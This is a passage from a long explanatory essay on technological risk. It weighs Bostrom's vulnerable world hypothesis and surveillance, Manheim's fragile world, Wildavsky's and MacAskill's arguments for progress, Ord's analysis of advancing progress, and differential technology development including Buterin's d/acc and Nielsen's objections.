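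Domestic surveillance would not prevent a first strike, because governments would be the attackers. Bostrom notes that strong control over citizens has historically helped states to fight larger wars. Preventing a first strike would require an authority able to make governments disarm and to inspect them afterwards. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the world would also need a way to make every country cut emissions.

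Some dangers would require both extremely effective policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom concludes that the two together would protect against most vulnerabilities, and that technology could then safely continue to develop.

### Does the urn contain a black ball?

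Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't estimate its probability, which is a serious gap, because he says the hypothesis supports surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to how probable it is.

History cannot fill the gap, because although human survival suggests that black balls have been rare among past inventions, we can learn little about the design of viruses from ploughs and steam engines. The hypothesis is also very hard to refute. The dangerous capabilities are supposed to arrive "at some point", so no period of safe progress can disprove it. If civilisation survives a frightening invention, a supporter can always say that the ball was only grey.

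The hypothesis still has some use, because the thought experiment shows that our safety from nuclear terrorism depends heavily on a fact of physics that nobody chose. But it does not show how often other technologies will lack such a barrier, and we would need at least a rough estimate of that to justify a policy as drastic as universal surveillance.

### The danger of permanent tyranny

Surveillance that can stop every terrorist can also stop every dissident, and Bostrom accepts that it could help despots prevent rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs. A world government would add a single point of failure, since no rival country would remain to show that people could live differently. Bostrom also observes that one superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone else could, in theory, satisfy the need for global governance.

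Monitoring would also harm innocent people by mistake. Suppose there are 8,000 would-be attackers among 8 billion people, and the software wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every attacker. Officers could clear most of them, but only by watching them closely. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of several cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

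Bostrom's main answer is that the warning before a catastrophe might be a matter of days, while countries can take decades to reach an agreement and a surveillance system would take years to build. A researcher could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon the next. Governments might therefore build the system in advance and use very little of its power until an emergency. Bostrom admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce it, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. He adds that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in panic.

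That last argument is persuasive only if governments are likely to build such a system anyway. Otherwise, starting early creates a danger that might never have arisen. The safeguards would also have to survive every later government. Civilisation could recover from devastation as Bostrom defines it, but a world tyranny with complete surveillance might never end. The case for risking such a tyranny is therefore much stronger if the black ball threatens extinction. Bostrom says his paper makes no overall judgement, and that he discusses the drawbacks only briefly because they are already well known.

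### Could technical defences do the job instead?

Bostrom's framework allows that defences could make such intrusive policing unnecessary, as anyone who shares Kurzweil's confidence in them might argue. A technology stops being a vulnerability once people can affordably prevent it from doing unacceptable damage, and Bostrom recommends better disease monitoring and air filters. But he doubts that such protection will always be possible, and thinks there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons. Even a good defence may arrive years after the weapon.

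The answer probably depends on the technology. Clean indoor air would protect people against many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones, without surveillance. There is no comparable protection against a nuclear bomb smuggled into a city.

### The fragile world

All of Bostrom's examples involve a particular destructive capability. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that even without such a capability, many individually harmless inventions could together endanger civilisation. As technologies come to depend on one another, a failure in one can spread to the rest. He proposes that if technology develops indefinitely, this fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

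He gives farming as an example. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and the family could often borrow from neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, a farmer and the neighbours may all be unable to run the irrigation or find out how much feed to order.

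Manheim uses a simple formula for a system that stops if any one of its N parts stops. If the parts fail independently with probabilities F₁ to F_N, the chance that the whole system fails is:

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

If 100 parts each have an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 9.5 percent, the same as the chance over a century from a hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

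If each part has an independent, equally reliable backup, a part and its backup fail together only once in a million years on average, and the chance that the whole system fails falls to about 1 in 10,000 a year. But a backup that depends on the same electricity supply or software company as the original part may fail at the same time. Manheim notes that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be, mainly against the faults they expected.

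His hypothesis therefore depends on whether people will keep neglecting resilience. He assumes that in at least one critical system, such as agriculture or communications, new technology will keep increasing efficiency at the expense of robustness. He also assumes that society will not become so rich that it can easily afford spare capacity, and that some weaknesses will remain hard to find in advance. He accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of these assumptions is wrong. The trend he describes is plausible, but governments and companies could decide to pay for more backups after a few bad failures.

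Bostrom's paper appeared before Manheim's and does not address this danger. Relinquishment would do little to reduce it, because there is no single invention to give up. Universal surveillance could even increase it if every country relied on the same system. A weaker version of the hypothesis, on the EA Forum, is that collapse, even if not inevitable, may deserve as much concern as extinction because rebuilding an advanced society even once would be very difficult. This version is easier to defend because it does not depend on fragility growing forever.

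## The view that progress is the main source of safety

A society that withholds a technology also loses whatever protection it would have provided. This loss is easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the patients who would have been saved by a vaccine that was never invented. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that the loss is usually greater than the danger avoided, and that a society becomes safer mainly by taking risks and learning from them.

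### Wildavsky on trial and error

Wildavsky started from the idea that safety and danger lie in the same objects and practices. In a radio interview, Social Thought's *Aaron Wildavsky*, he gave the example of chlorine, which makes water safe to drink by killing germs but also forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen. Another of his examples was the potato, whose skin contains both vitamins and the poisons that protect the plant from predators. Nielsen makes a similar point about knowledge. Wildavsky concluded that since nobody can choose only the safe things and reject the dangerous ones, societies need a process that gradually finds more of the good effects and fewer of the bad.

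He compared two strategies. Anticipation means predicting harms and preventing them. In its strictest form, which he called "trial without error", nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it is harmless. Resilience means letting people try things, learning from the harm that results and recovering from it.

Anticipation requires knowing what will go wrong and how likely it is. Wildavsky said he had looked for important developments in his lifetime that someone had predicted, and had found none. That is an exaggeration, since Szilard foresaw the nuclear chain reaction years before anyone produced one. But a government that guards against every imaginable harm will spend much of its money on harms that would never have happened or would have been mild.

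Safety margins can also multiply without anyone noticing. Engineers used to add a margin once, by estimating the maximum load on a bridge and then building it to carry many times more. Wildavsky complained that risk assessors had started to add a margin at every step of a long calculation. If each of ten steps doubles the estimated danger, the final figure is 1,024 times too high, and officials can no longer tell how dangerous the hazard is.

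A resilient society can respond to harms it did not predict. AIDS took almost everyone by surprise, so nobody could have prepared a treatment, but the United States already had a biotechnology industry that could start looking for one. Wildavsky used the phrase "richer is safer" to sum up his view that health and safety depend on such general resources, including wealth, knowledge and communications, which people can use for purposes they did not foresee.

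In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), a review of several books on risk, the sociologist James Short highlights what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice. Under this rule, a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. In a market, for example, some firms go bankrupt and others learn from them. If the government rescues every firm, the economy may become less able to adapt to a new threat.

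Wildavsky applied the same reasoning to nuclear power. Four days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, he wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, denying that the accident refuted his earlier claim that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. Later events partly support him. The accident killed nobody, and American operators afterwards improved their training and set up an organisation to share lessons from mistakes. But the accident was a useful lesson partly because engineers had anticipated one and given the reactor a strong containment building.

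In the interview he did say that people should prevent a danger when they know what will happen, how and when, and have a remedy that is no worse than the danger itself. He also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

Short thinks Wildavsky went too far in arguing that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers because people keep getting safer while new hazards keep appearing. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that people are healthier partly because governments monitored health closely. He also objects that the people who suffer from an error are often not those who benefit from the experiment. Wildavsky acknowledged that he was counting total benefits and harms and had little to say about who receives them.

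### MacAskill on stagnation

Wildavsky wrote mostly about hazards such as chemicals and industrial accidents. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill extended the concern about too little progress to the survival of civilisation. He worried that progress might stop even if nobody tried to stop it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he said that ideas are getting harder to find. Einstein developed special relativity while working in a patent office, but physicists needed a collider costing billions of dollars to find the Higgs boson. A Happier World, a video series that summarises the book, cites an estimate that each doubling of technological advancement takes four times as much research as the one before. If the research workforce stayed the same size and one doubling took 10 years, the next would take 40 years and the one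 after 160.

Societies have kept up so far by employing far more researchers. This cannot continue forever, because the world's population will probably stop growing and no country can employ more than 100 percent of its people in research. MacAskill took the standard models to imply that growth would level off after about another century's worth of progress. In the book he put the chance of a drift towards stagnation this century at one in three, though he later said this was probably a little high. He saw AI that can do research as the main way to avoid stagnation, so his concern applies mostly if such AI takes a long time to arrive.

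Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill treats an economic model as a guide to the distant future. The economist Chad Jones, whose work MacAskill relies on, had warned that his results were not a forecast. Schliesser also says the book neglects how much the world would gain from educating everyone as well as Switzerland educates its people. MacAskill partly answers this in the interview, where he says enormous numbers of people could contribute to research if they were not born into poverty. Better education would delay stagnation, but it could not provide an endless supply of new researchers.

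The forecast is therefore uncertain, but a halt to progress would do the same harm whatever caused it. A treaty that stopped all research would expose people to the same dangers as a shortage of ideas.

### How slower progress could raise risk

Slower progress raises risk mainly by prolonging exposure to dangers that already exist. MacAskill imagines a world that has learned to engineer diseases but not to defend against them, and faces a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year. If researchers would complete the defences in 50 years at the present speed, the chance of catastrophe before then is about 4.9 percent. At half the speed, the work would take 100 years and the chance would rise to about 9.5 percent. If progress stopped permanently, catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

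Aschenbrenner, in *The Risks of Stagnation*, makes the same argument against people who see an end to economic growth as the safe choice. He accepts that faster growth could raise the danger at first, but expects it to get humanity through the time of perils sooner. Like Sagan, he assumes the perils will end. His argument also applies only to a slowdown that delays the defences. For example, a ban on making diseases more contagious would not prolong anyone's exposure if vaccine research continued at full speed.

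The risk of extinction from natural hazards is a much weaker reason to hurry. Even a century's delay in developing defences would add less than about 1 in 8,700 to that risk, by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit. But at the same limit, a permanent halt would leave about a 68 percent chance of natural extinction over a million years. Slower progress does far more harm through ordinary epidemics, famines and earthquakes, which kill many people without threatening the species.

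A society can also run out of something it depends on. A world that never advanced beyond the technology of the 1920s would eventually have exhausted its fossil fuels and, according to a video by A Happier World, collapsed. A full halt to progress makes running out unavoidable for any society that relies on a resource it cannot renew or replace, while a slowdown causes a shortage only if the replacement then arrives too late. For example, if a fuel will last 80 years and its replacement is 50 years away, research at half speed would leave a gap of 20 years.

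But slower economic growth might also make the fuel last longer, because people would burn less of it. The example is also weaker now, since a world that stopped developing new technology today would already know how to build solar panels and nuclear reactors. It would still need enough metal and other materials to keep replacing them.

The last mechanism is political. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that people are more tolerant and cooperative when their living standards are rising. When incomes stop growing, one group can gain only if another loses. This could raise the risk of war and make it harder for governments to agree on limits on dangerous technology.

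Growth can slow without having this effect if most people still see their incomes rise, and a country's total output can grow while most of its people gain nothing. The historical evidence is mixed. The Depression of the 1930s helped the Nazis take power, but in the same decade the United States created its system of old-age pensions. Japan has remained a democracy through about thirty years of slow growth. MacAskill found Friedman's claim plausible but was not very confident in it.

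MacAskill's political worry is about a halt that lasts for centuries. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) quotes a passage in which he suggests that a stagnant world would have less economic reason to encourage critical thinking, and that values favouring hierarchy and conformity might spread instead. Liberal democracy might also disappear because so much can happen in several hundred years. But values could improve in that time too, and MacAskill said he was agnostic about which was more likely. Schliesser criticises him for giving institutions almost no role in the argument. The omission matters because laws and constitutions might preserve a tolerant society even if its economy stood still.

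Of the four mechanisms, only longer exposure clearly makes a modest slowdown dangerous for humanity's survival. The other three apply mainly when progress halts or nearly halts. Growth of 2 percent a year instead of 3 is not stagnation, though advocates of progress sometimes cite the dangers of stagnation as a reason to progress as fast as possible.

A slowdown could turn into a halt, though. If the number of researchers eventually falls, as Jones's model allows, work postponed now may be much harder to finish later. This is a reason to be careful about long delays, but it matters little for a pause of a few months in one field.

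### Crawford, Andreessen and Deutsch

People who see progress as the main source of safety disagree about how much deliberate effort safety requires. Jason Crawford, who founded the organisation Roots of Progress, thinks technology probably creates risk by default. Inventors usually want more speed, power or efficiency, and danger can be a side effect. Technology creates safety when people make safety one of their goals.

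Crawford admits that people have often failed to predict the risks of new technologies or to act on their predictions. When X-rays were new, the public worried about men using them to see through women's clothes and overlooked burns and cancer. Alexander Fleming did foresee that bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics, but doctors overprescribed the drugs anyway. Crawford concludes that societies need to get better at both. He gives anticipation a larger role than Wildavsky did, because the usual approach of waiting for people to die and then fixing the cause cannot work for existential risk. He still opposes slowing all progress for safety, because most risky technologies are also extremely valuable.

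He calls his attitude solutionism, meaning that people should take problems seriously and expect to solve them. The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* adds that people were slow to worry about AI because most did not believe it would work. Doubts about technology can therefore lead people to underestimate its dangers as well as exaggerate them.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology has caused. He counts the ideas of existential risk, the precautionary principle and tech ethics among the enemies of progress. He also calls deaths a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but people held it back.

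Andreessen is right that delay can kill people, since patients die waiting for a cure. But a technology can also kill people who would otherwise have lived, and he does not explain how to compare the two risks. Without that comparison, his argument would support releasing a drug before anyone had tested it.

Andreessen's tone is not typical of the wider progress movement. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford discuss how progress studies relates to effective altruism, which has funded much of the work on existential risk. Collier observes that both movements are very interested in how to steer technology. The subtitle is a joking hope that Andreessen will not read the conversation and polarise everyone again.

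The physicist David Deutsch gives the view a more philosophical basis in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics permit if they have the right knowledge. In his view, problems will always arise, many of them unforeseeable, but all can be solved. A society that slows the growth of knowledge to avoid the dangers it can foresee therefore becomes less able to deal with those it cannot. Deutsch also expects open societies to stay ahead of destructive groups because they are better at correcting their mistakes.

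But as Deutsch accepts, people can still die from a soluble problem before anyone solves it. A smallpox vaccine was physically possible throughout the centuries in which the disease killed hundreds of millions of people. Open societies may learn faster than their enemies and still lose if attack is much easier than defence. Deutsch's argument is a good reason to keep learning, but people need some other way to decide what to learn first.

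### When the first error is final

Trial and error works only if somebody survives the error. Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, which allows a part to fail so that the whole can learn, assumes that the failure stays within that part. This is usually true of a bankrupt firm or a damaged reactor, but not of a contagious disease that kills most of humanity. Physicists also couldn't have learned anything from the first atomic test if it had ignited the atmosphere.

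Wildavsky recognised part of the problem. Short quotes his advice to sample the unknown "in small doses", which is sensible for a new drug that doctors can give to a few volunteers but less helpful for something that multiplies after its release. Short himself warns that damage to the natural world might pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible.

The difficulty is clearest in Wildavsky's defence of genetically engineered organisms. He pointed out that nobody had even caught a cold from them, and thought it foolish to give up large benefits because of a remote danger. He was probably right about frost-resistant crops. But a clean record rules out only fairly frequent disasters. If 1,000 independent releases have caused no disaster, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 per release, because at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none. That risk might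 be acceptable if the worst outcome were a ruined harvest, but it would be far too high if a release could start a pandemic that killed billions.

Rising life expectancy shows that the benefits of past technology have outweighed its everyday harms. But this evidence is also inconclusive, because life expectancy could keep rising until the year before a catastrophe.

Much of Wildavsky's case still holds despite this objection. Even an unforeseen disease may be easier to contain in a country with good hospitals and many biologists. Small accidents can also teach people how to prevent larger ones, if laboratories report them. But his method is a poor guide to the few experiments that could cause a global disaster, which need anticipation even though forecasts are unreliable.

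### Ord on advancing progress

Even if progress has made life better, having it sooner may not be better. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, moral norms and everything else one year ahead of schedule. Quality of life is generally rising, so people in almost every later year would be better off. But humanity will end one day, and the value of the burst depends on whether that end also comes a year sooner.

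The effect of making all progress happen a year earlier depends on how humanity ends. If the end has a fixed date, such as when the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, humanity skips one year at today's quality of life and gains one at the final quality, which may be much higher. If the end instead comes from a technology that destroys its inventors soon after they discover it, that discovery also happens a year earlier. People then pass through the same stages as before, but they lose a year at today's quality without gaining one at the end.

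Let N be the value of a year now, F the value of a final year, and p the probability that the date of the end is fixed. The expected gain from advancing everything by a year is:

p(F − N) − (1 − p)N = pF − N

Advancing progress is therefore worthwhile if p is greater than N/F. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, a chance of just over 10 percent that the date is fixed is enough. Ord gives this example and considers it a promising way to rescue the case for progress. He shows that the usual argument for advancing progress leaves out a question that could reverse the answer, and that historical evidence of rising living standards cannot settle. He does not claim that advancing progress is bad.

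He also weakens two of the other arguments for speed. Protection from natural threats would lengthen humanity's future very little, because natural extinction risk is already so low. Steady growth might keep societies stable, but that would be a reason to speed up when growth is 2 percent and perhaps to slow down when it is 5 percent. He also lists running out of resources among the endings that progress itself could bring forward, whereas the argument about stagnation treats it as a danger of too little progress.

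The argument from longer exposure is stronger. In a note, Ord mentions state risk, where moving everything forward by a year would let humanity skip a year of today's danger. If that year's danger is 0.1 percent and humanity would otherwise be likely to survive, skipping it raises the chance of reaching safety by nearly 0.1 percentage points. If reaching safety means another 10,000 years, the higher chance adds almost 10 years on average, compared with the single year lost when progress brings the end forward. Aschenbrenner's conclusion could therefore be right, but only if much of the danger is state risk and that risk later falls.

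Ord does not challenge the argument that progress may be better than permanent stagnation. Someone can therefore share MacAskill's fear of lasting stagnation and still doubt that reaching every stage of progress a year sooner would make humanity safer.

Ord's calculation also applies only to advancing everything together. If advancing everything were harmful on balance, advancing some kinds of progress could still do good, but advancing the rest would then do even more harm than the average. He suggests that it may be right to speed up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay some scientific, technological and economic progress.

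## The view that protective technologies can be developed first

Ord's suggestion to speed up some kinds of progress and delay others is a form of differential technology development. Its supporters accept that someone will probably invent most dangerous technologies eventually, but think societies can influence whether defences against them arrive first.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Nothing about sailing made that order impossible, and it could have spared the Americas the epidemics that European ships brought. He finds a very early attempt at this strategy in ancient China, where the followers of Mo Zi taught threatened cities how to withstand sieges, hoping to make conquest impractical.

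### Bostrom's proposal

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom introduced the idea as an answer to the weakness of bans. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology that had large commercial potential and needed no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violators do limited harm. But with machines that copy themselves in the wild, "even a single breach could be terminal".

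He therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that would make other technologies safer. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could attack. He considered research neutral if it helped attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country did it and so gained a lead over its potential enemies.

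Bostrom's most surprising candidate for early development was superintelligence, whose dangers he later made famous. He argued that people would have to face those dangers eventually. If superintelligence came first, it could help them with everything that followed, for example by shortening the time between the first dangerous nanotechnology and an adequate defence. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

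Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when they arrive, but having superintelligence first would reduce the risk from nanotechnology to 2 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If superintelligence comes first, it is 0.9 × 0.98, or about 88 percent. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If researchers could use a delay to bring its risk below 2 percent, developing nanotechnology first would be safer.

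Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, adds that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, which would make nanotechnology more dangerous. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders whether opinion changed partly because people worried publicly about nanotechnology in 2002 and now worry about AI. Yet he finds it at least plausible that superintelligence will be essential for developing defences.

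Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still help, just as most people are better off with a lock on the front door even though it does not stop a determined burglar. Nielsen suggests that public opposition to nuclear power, which Brown and Duguid also cited, worked like a partial ban by making some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive to develop. Such a delay may be enough if researchers use it to build a defence.

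### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) developed Bostrom's suggestion into a framework for governments, companies and research funders. They renamed the approach in the journal version, Sandbrink's *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Efforts to make innovation responsible have mostly dealt with one technology at a time, whereas this framework is meant to identify technologies that reduce the risks of others. The team's summary on the EA Forum describes three kinds of these technologies.

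A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, took many years to install them properly and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that designers should include safety features from the start. Software that checks orders for synthetic DNA is another safety technology. It needs further research because comparing each order with a list of known pathogens can miss a dangerous new sequence.

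A defensive technology reduces the harm a risky technology can do without changing that technology. For example, a vaccine that worked against a whole family of viruses would protect people from engineered members as well as natural ones. Another example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which are expected to break nearly all the codes now in use once they are powerful enough. Cryptographers are trying to replace those codes before anyone builds such a machine. They need to finish well before then, because a spy can record an encrypted message now and read it years later.

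A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal-fired power station. Sandberg also gives the example of vaccinating wild animals. Scientists have proposed vaccines that spread from one animal to the next. These would be cheap, but to make them scientists would have to learn how to design contagious viruses, which is dangerous. A vaccine that did not rely on a virus could protect the animals without that danger.

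Sandbrink and colleagues present the framework as a way to generate ideas, which governments should then examine more broadly. For example, a safer substitute might cost too much, or a defence might protect only the people who can afford it.

### Foresight and influence over timing

The strategy works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay the technology or its defences. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

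Sandberg gives some examples of people failing to foresee the effects of a technology. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design a stealth bomber.

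But some dangers are easier to foresee, such as those that follow from a technology's defining feature. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so they could predict that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than an ordinary one. An experiment meant to make a virus more contagious also carries an obvious risk. Dangers are also easier to foresee when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Cars spread slowly enough for engineers to study accidents and add seat belts, crumple zones and airbags.

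There is good evidence that governments can speed up the development of a technology. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably advanced the atomic bomb and the Moon landing by at least a decade. But both projects were unusual, because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and was motivated by fear of a rival. A smaller sum may have a large effect in a neglected field, where researchers often learn the most from the first few studies. Sandberg suggests that unglamorous fields are often good candidates for such funding.

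Promoting a defence also requires less agreement than stopping a weapon. Suppose 20 laboratories independently decide whether to pursue a dangerous project, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If 20 funders each have a 5 percent chance of paying for a useful defence, the chance that at least one does is also about 64 percent. The first result is an example of what Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas called the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the curse becomes a blessing when the project is beneficial. But a single overconfident funder can also pay for a supposed defence that makes matters worse.

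### Defensive acceleration

The best-known recent version of the strategy comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Fortune (2023) described his essay, *My techno-optimism*, as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology is very harmful, but thought AI was fundamentally different and needed special care. He called his alternative "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential.

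In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines how a city might deal with a new virus in 2042. A day after scientists publish its genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary medical equipment follow within weeks. Filters and ventilation have already made indoor air much safer. About 60 percent of people wear masks when their testers detect the virus and stay at home if they are infected. This is enough to bring the average number of people each patient infects below one, so the outbreak dies out without compulsory measures.

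The scenario shows how Buterin's aims differ from Bostrom's. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies especially worth promoting, partly because it would help governments enforce regulations. His later "freedom tag" is one of the schemes Buterin wants to avoid. Buterin argues that the central authority is often itself a source of danger. He says that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, whose origin is still disputed, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. Unchained quotes his complaint about plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

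He also thinks easy defence helps to preserve freedom, and democratic Switzerland is one of his models. If attack is easy, he expects people either to fight until the strongest take power or to accept a protector who never gives it up. This may often be right, but strong defences can protect a dictator from rebellion just as well as a democracy from invasion.

Decentralisation can also make misuse harder to prevent. If every clinic could make a new vaccine from published instructions, the world would respond to outbreaks much faster, but many more people might also be able to make something harmful, depending on how the equipment worked. Limiting production to a few closely monitored suppliers, as Bostrom recommended for DNA, would make policing easier but give those suppliers and their inspectors more power. Air filters avoid this trade-off because they help everyone and have almost no use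 as weapons.

Buterin took most seriously an objection from AI safety researchers, who said that the world might not have decades to build defences before very powerful AI arrived. If so, it would also have to slow the dangerous work. In 2025 he proposed making people legally liable for harm caused by AI and, if that was not enough, creating a way to temporarily restrict computing power. This brought him closer to Bostrom's original proposal, which included delay.

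Some investors have started to support defensive technology. In 2024 Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start companies, announced a programme for founders interested in defensive acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, the firm paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. It then helped them prepare to raise money for another 12 weeks. Governments fund such work too. Through its Safe Genes programme, the American military research agency DARPA has sought ways to block gene editing, reverse it and clean up after modified organisms escape.

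Private investment cannot provide every kind of protection. Nielsen argues that markets are good at making products safer when the danger to the customer is immediate and obvious, as with aircraft. They do much worse when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread across many people. An employer might pay for cleaner office air because its staff would fall ill less often. But no single customer has much reason to pay for monitoring a whole country's sewage for new viruses, so governments or charities usually have to do it.

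### Nielsen's objection

Nielsen supports the goal of making technology safer, but he doubts whether anyone can reliably say which technologies do so. He writes that "one person's offensive technology is another person's defensive technology", and that well-informed people often think the answer is obvious but disagree about what it is. Some tell him that brain-computer interfaces are clearly protective because they could help people keep up with advanced AI. Others think they are clearly dangerous because a company or government could use them to influence people's thoughts.

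Nielsen's military examples show why a weapon's design does not determine whether it is offensive or defensive. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons, such as missiles on hidden submarines, that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. It is offensive because it can destroy another country, but also defensive because it deters attack. He thinks the balance between these roles depends on the owning country's institutions, its policy on using force, its relations with other countries and how easily it could use the same missiles to strike first.

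A missile shield destroys only incoming missiles, yet it may make war more likely. President Reagan proposed one for the United States in the 1980s, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". Suppose a country has a shield that stops 90 percent of missiles, and its rival has 1,000. If the rival attacks first, 100 missiles get through, which is enough to destroy the country. If the country attacks first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the shield faces only 100 and lets through 10. The shield therefore protects the country much better if it attacks first. The rival may fear such an attack, and in a crisis it might fire before it loses its missiles.

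This can happen even if the shield's owner wants only to be safe, because other countries may react to what they think the owner could do. People usually worry that a dual-use technology will be misused, but a shield could raise the danger while working as intended.

Vaccines are a more favourable case. Nielsen thinks they are clearly protective on balance, but a government could deny a vaccine to its enemies or develop one as part of a biological weapons programme. He mentions historical accounts of invaders who relied on their own greater immunity when they deliberately infected native peoples with smallpox. A vaccine that everyone can obtain gives an aggressor no such advantage, so publishing the formula and building factories in many countries would make the vaccine more reliably defensive.

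Even people who are equally worried about climate change disagree about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. One proposal is to spread tiny particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. Many people see this as a possible defence against severe warming, but the climate scientist Alan Robock has pointed out that reflecting sunlight might disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of a large share of the world's people. Bostrom warned against developing forms of geoengineering that would let an individual drastically change the climate.

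People also disagree about whether to study solar climate intervention. The article *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the world may one day have no other way to avert catastrophic harm, and so needs to know whether the method is feasible and safe. It objects that critics opposed even a harmless experiment in Sweden. Moral hazard here means the fear that the prospect of a technical remedy will weaken efforts to cut emissions. If that fear is justified, research can increase the danger from climate change even if nobody ever uses the results.

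These disagreements matter because funders are already paying for technologies they regard as protective. Nielsen worries that some grants could create more problems than they solve. He also observes that the approach uses technology to solve problems caused by technology, which shifts power from everyone else to technical experts.

### Clear cases and changed judgements

Nielsen concedes that the classification is often reasonably clear for existing technologies, such as flame-resistant building materials and aircraft safety engineering. Sandberg similarly argues that people may not know whether encryption or the internet does more good than harm, but they can tell that solar power is roughly beneficial and that a new, long-lasting poison is roughly harmful. He adds that people often disagree about whether a technology is good but less often about what would make it safer.

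This is a good answer for a funder with a limited budget, who can support air filters and not missile shields. But Bostrom introduced the idea to guide decisions about technologies that do not exist yet, and those are the hardest to classify. Sandberg himself says the strategy is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often mixed.

Funders can sometimes reduce the uncertainty by judging a particular plan instead of a whole technology. For example, a vaccine plan could specify who will receive it. This is harder with a missile shield, because a rival also has to believe the plan. Reagan offered to share his shield with the Soviet Union, but its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not believe him.

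Another reply is that people can change their minds when they learn more. Refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous, until manufacturers replaced it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs seemed a very successful safety measure because they were non-toxic and did not burn. But they were so stable that they drifted up to the ozone layer and damaged it. Governments then restricted CFCs, and manufacturers adopted substitutes. BRINK comments that there was fortunately enough time between the early warnings and this response to prevent even greater harm.

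CFCs show that wrongly classifying a technology as protective need not be disastrous, but the conditions were favourable. The damage built up over decades, scientists could measure it, and it stopped growing once people released less of the gases. If a self-spreading vaccine turned out to be harmful, people might have no time to reconsider. The more quickly and irreversibly a technology could do damage, the more certain people need to be before they call it protective.

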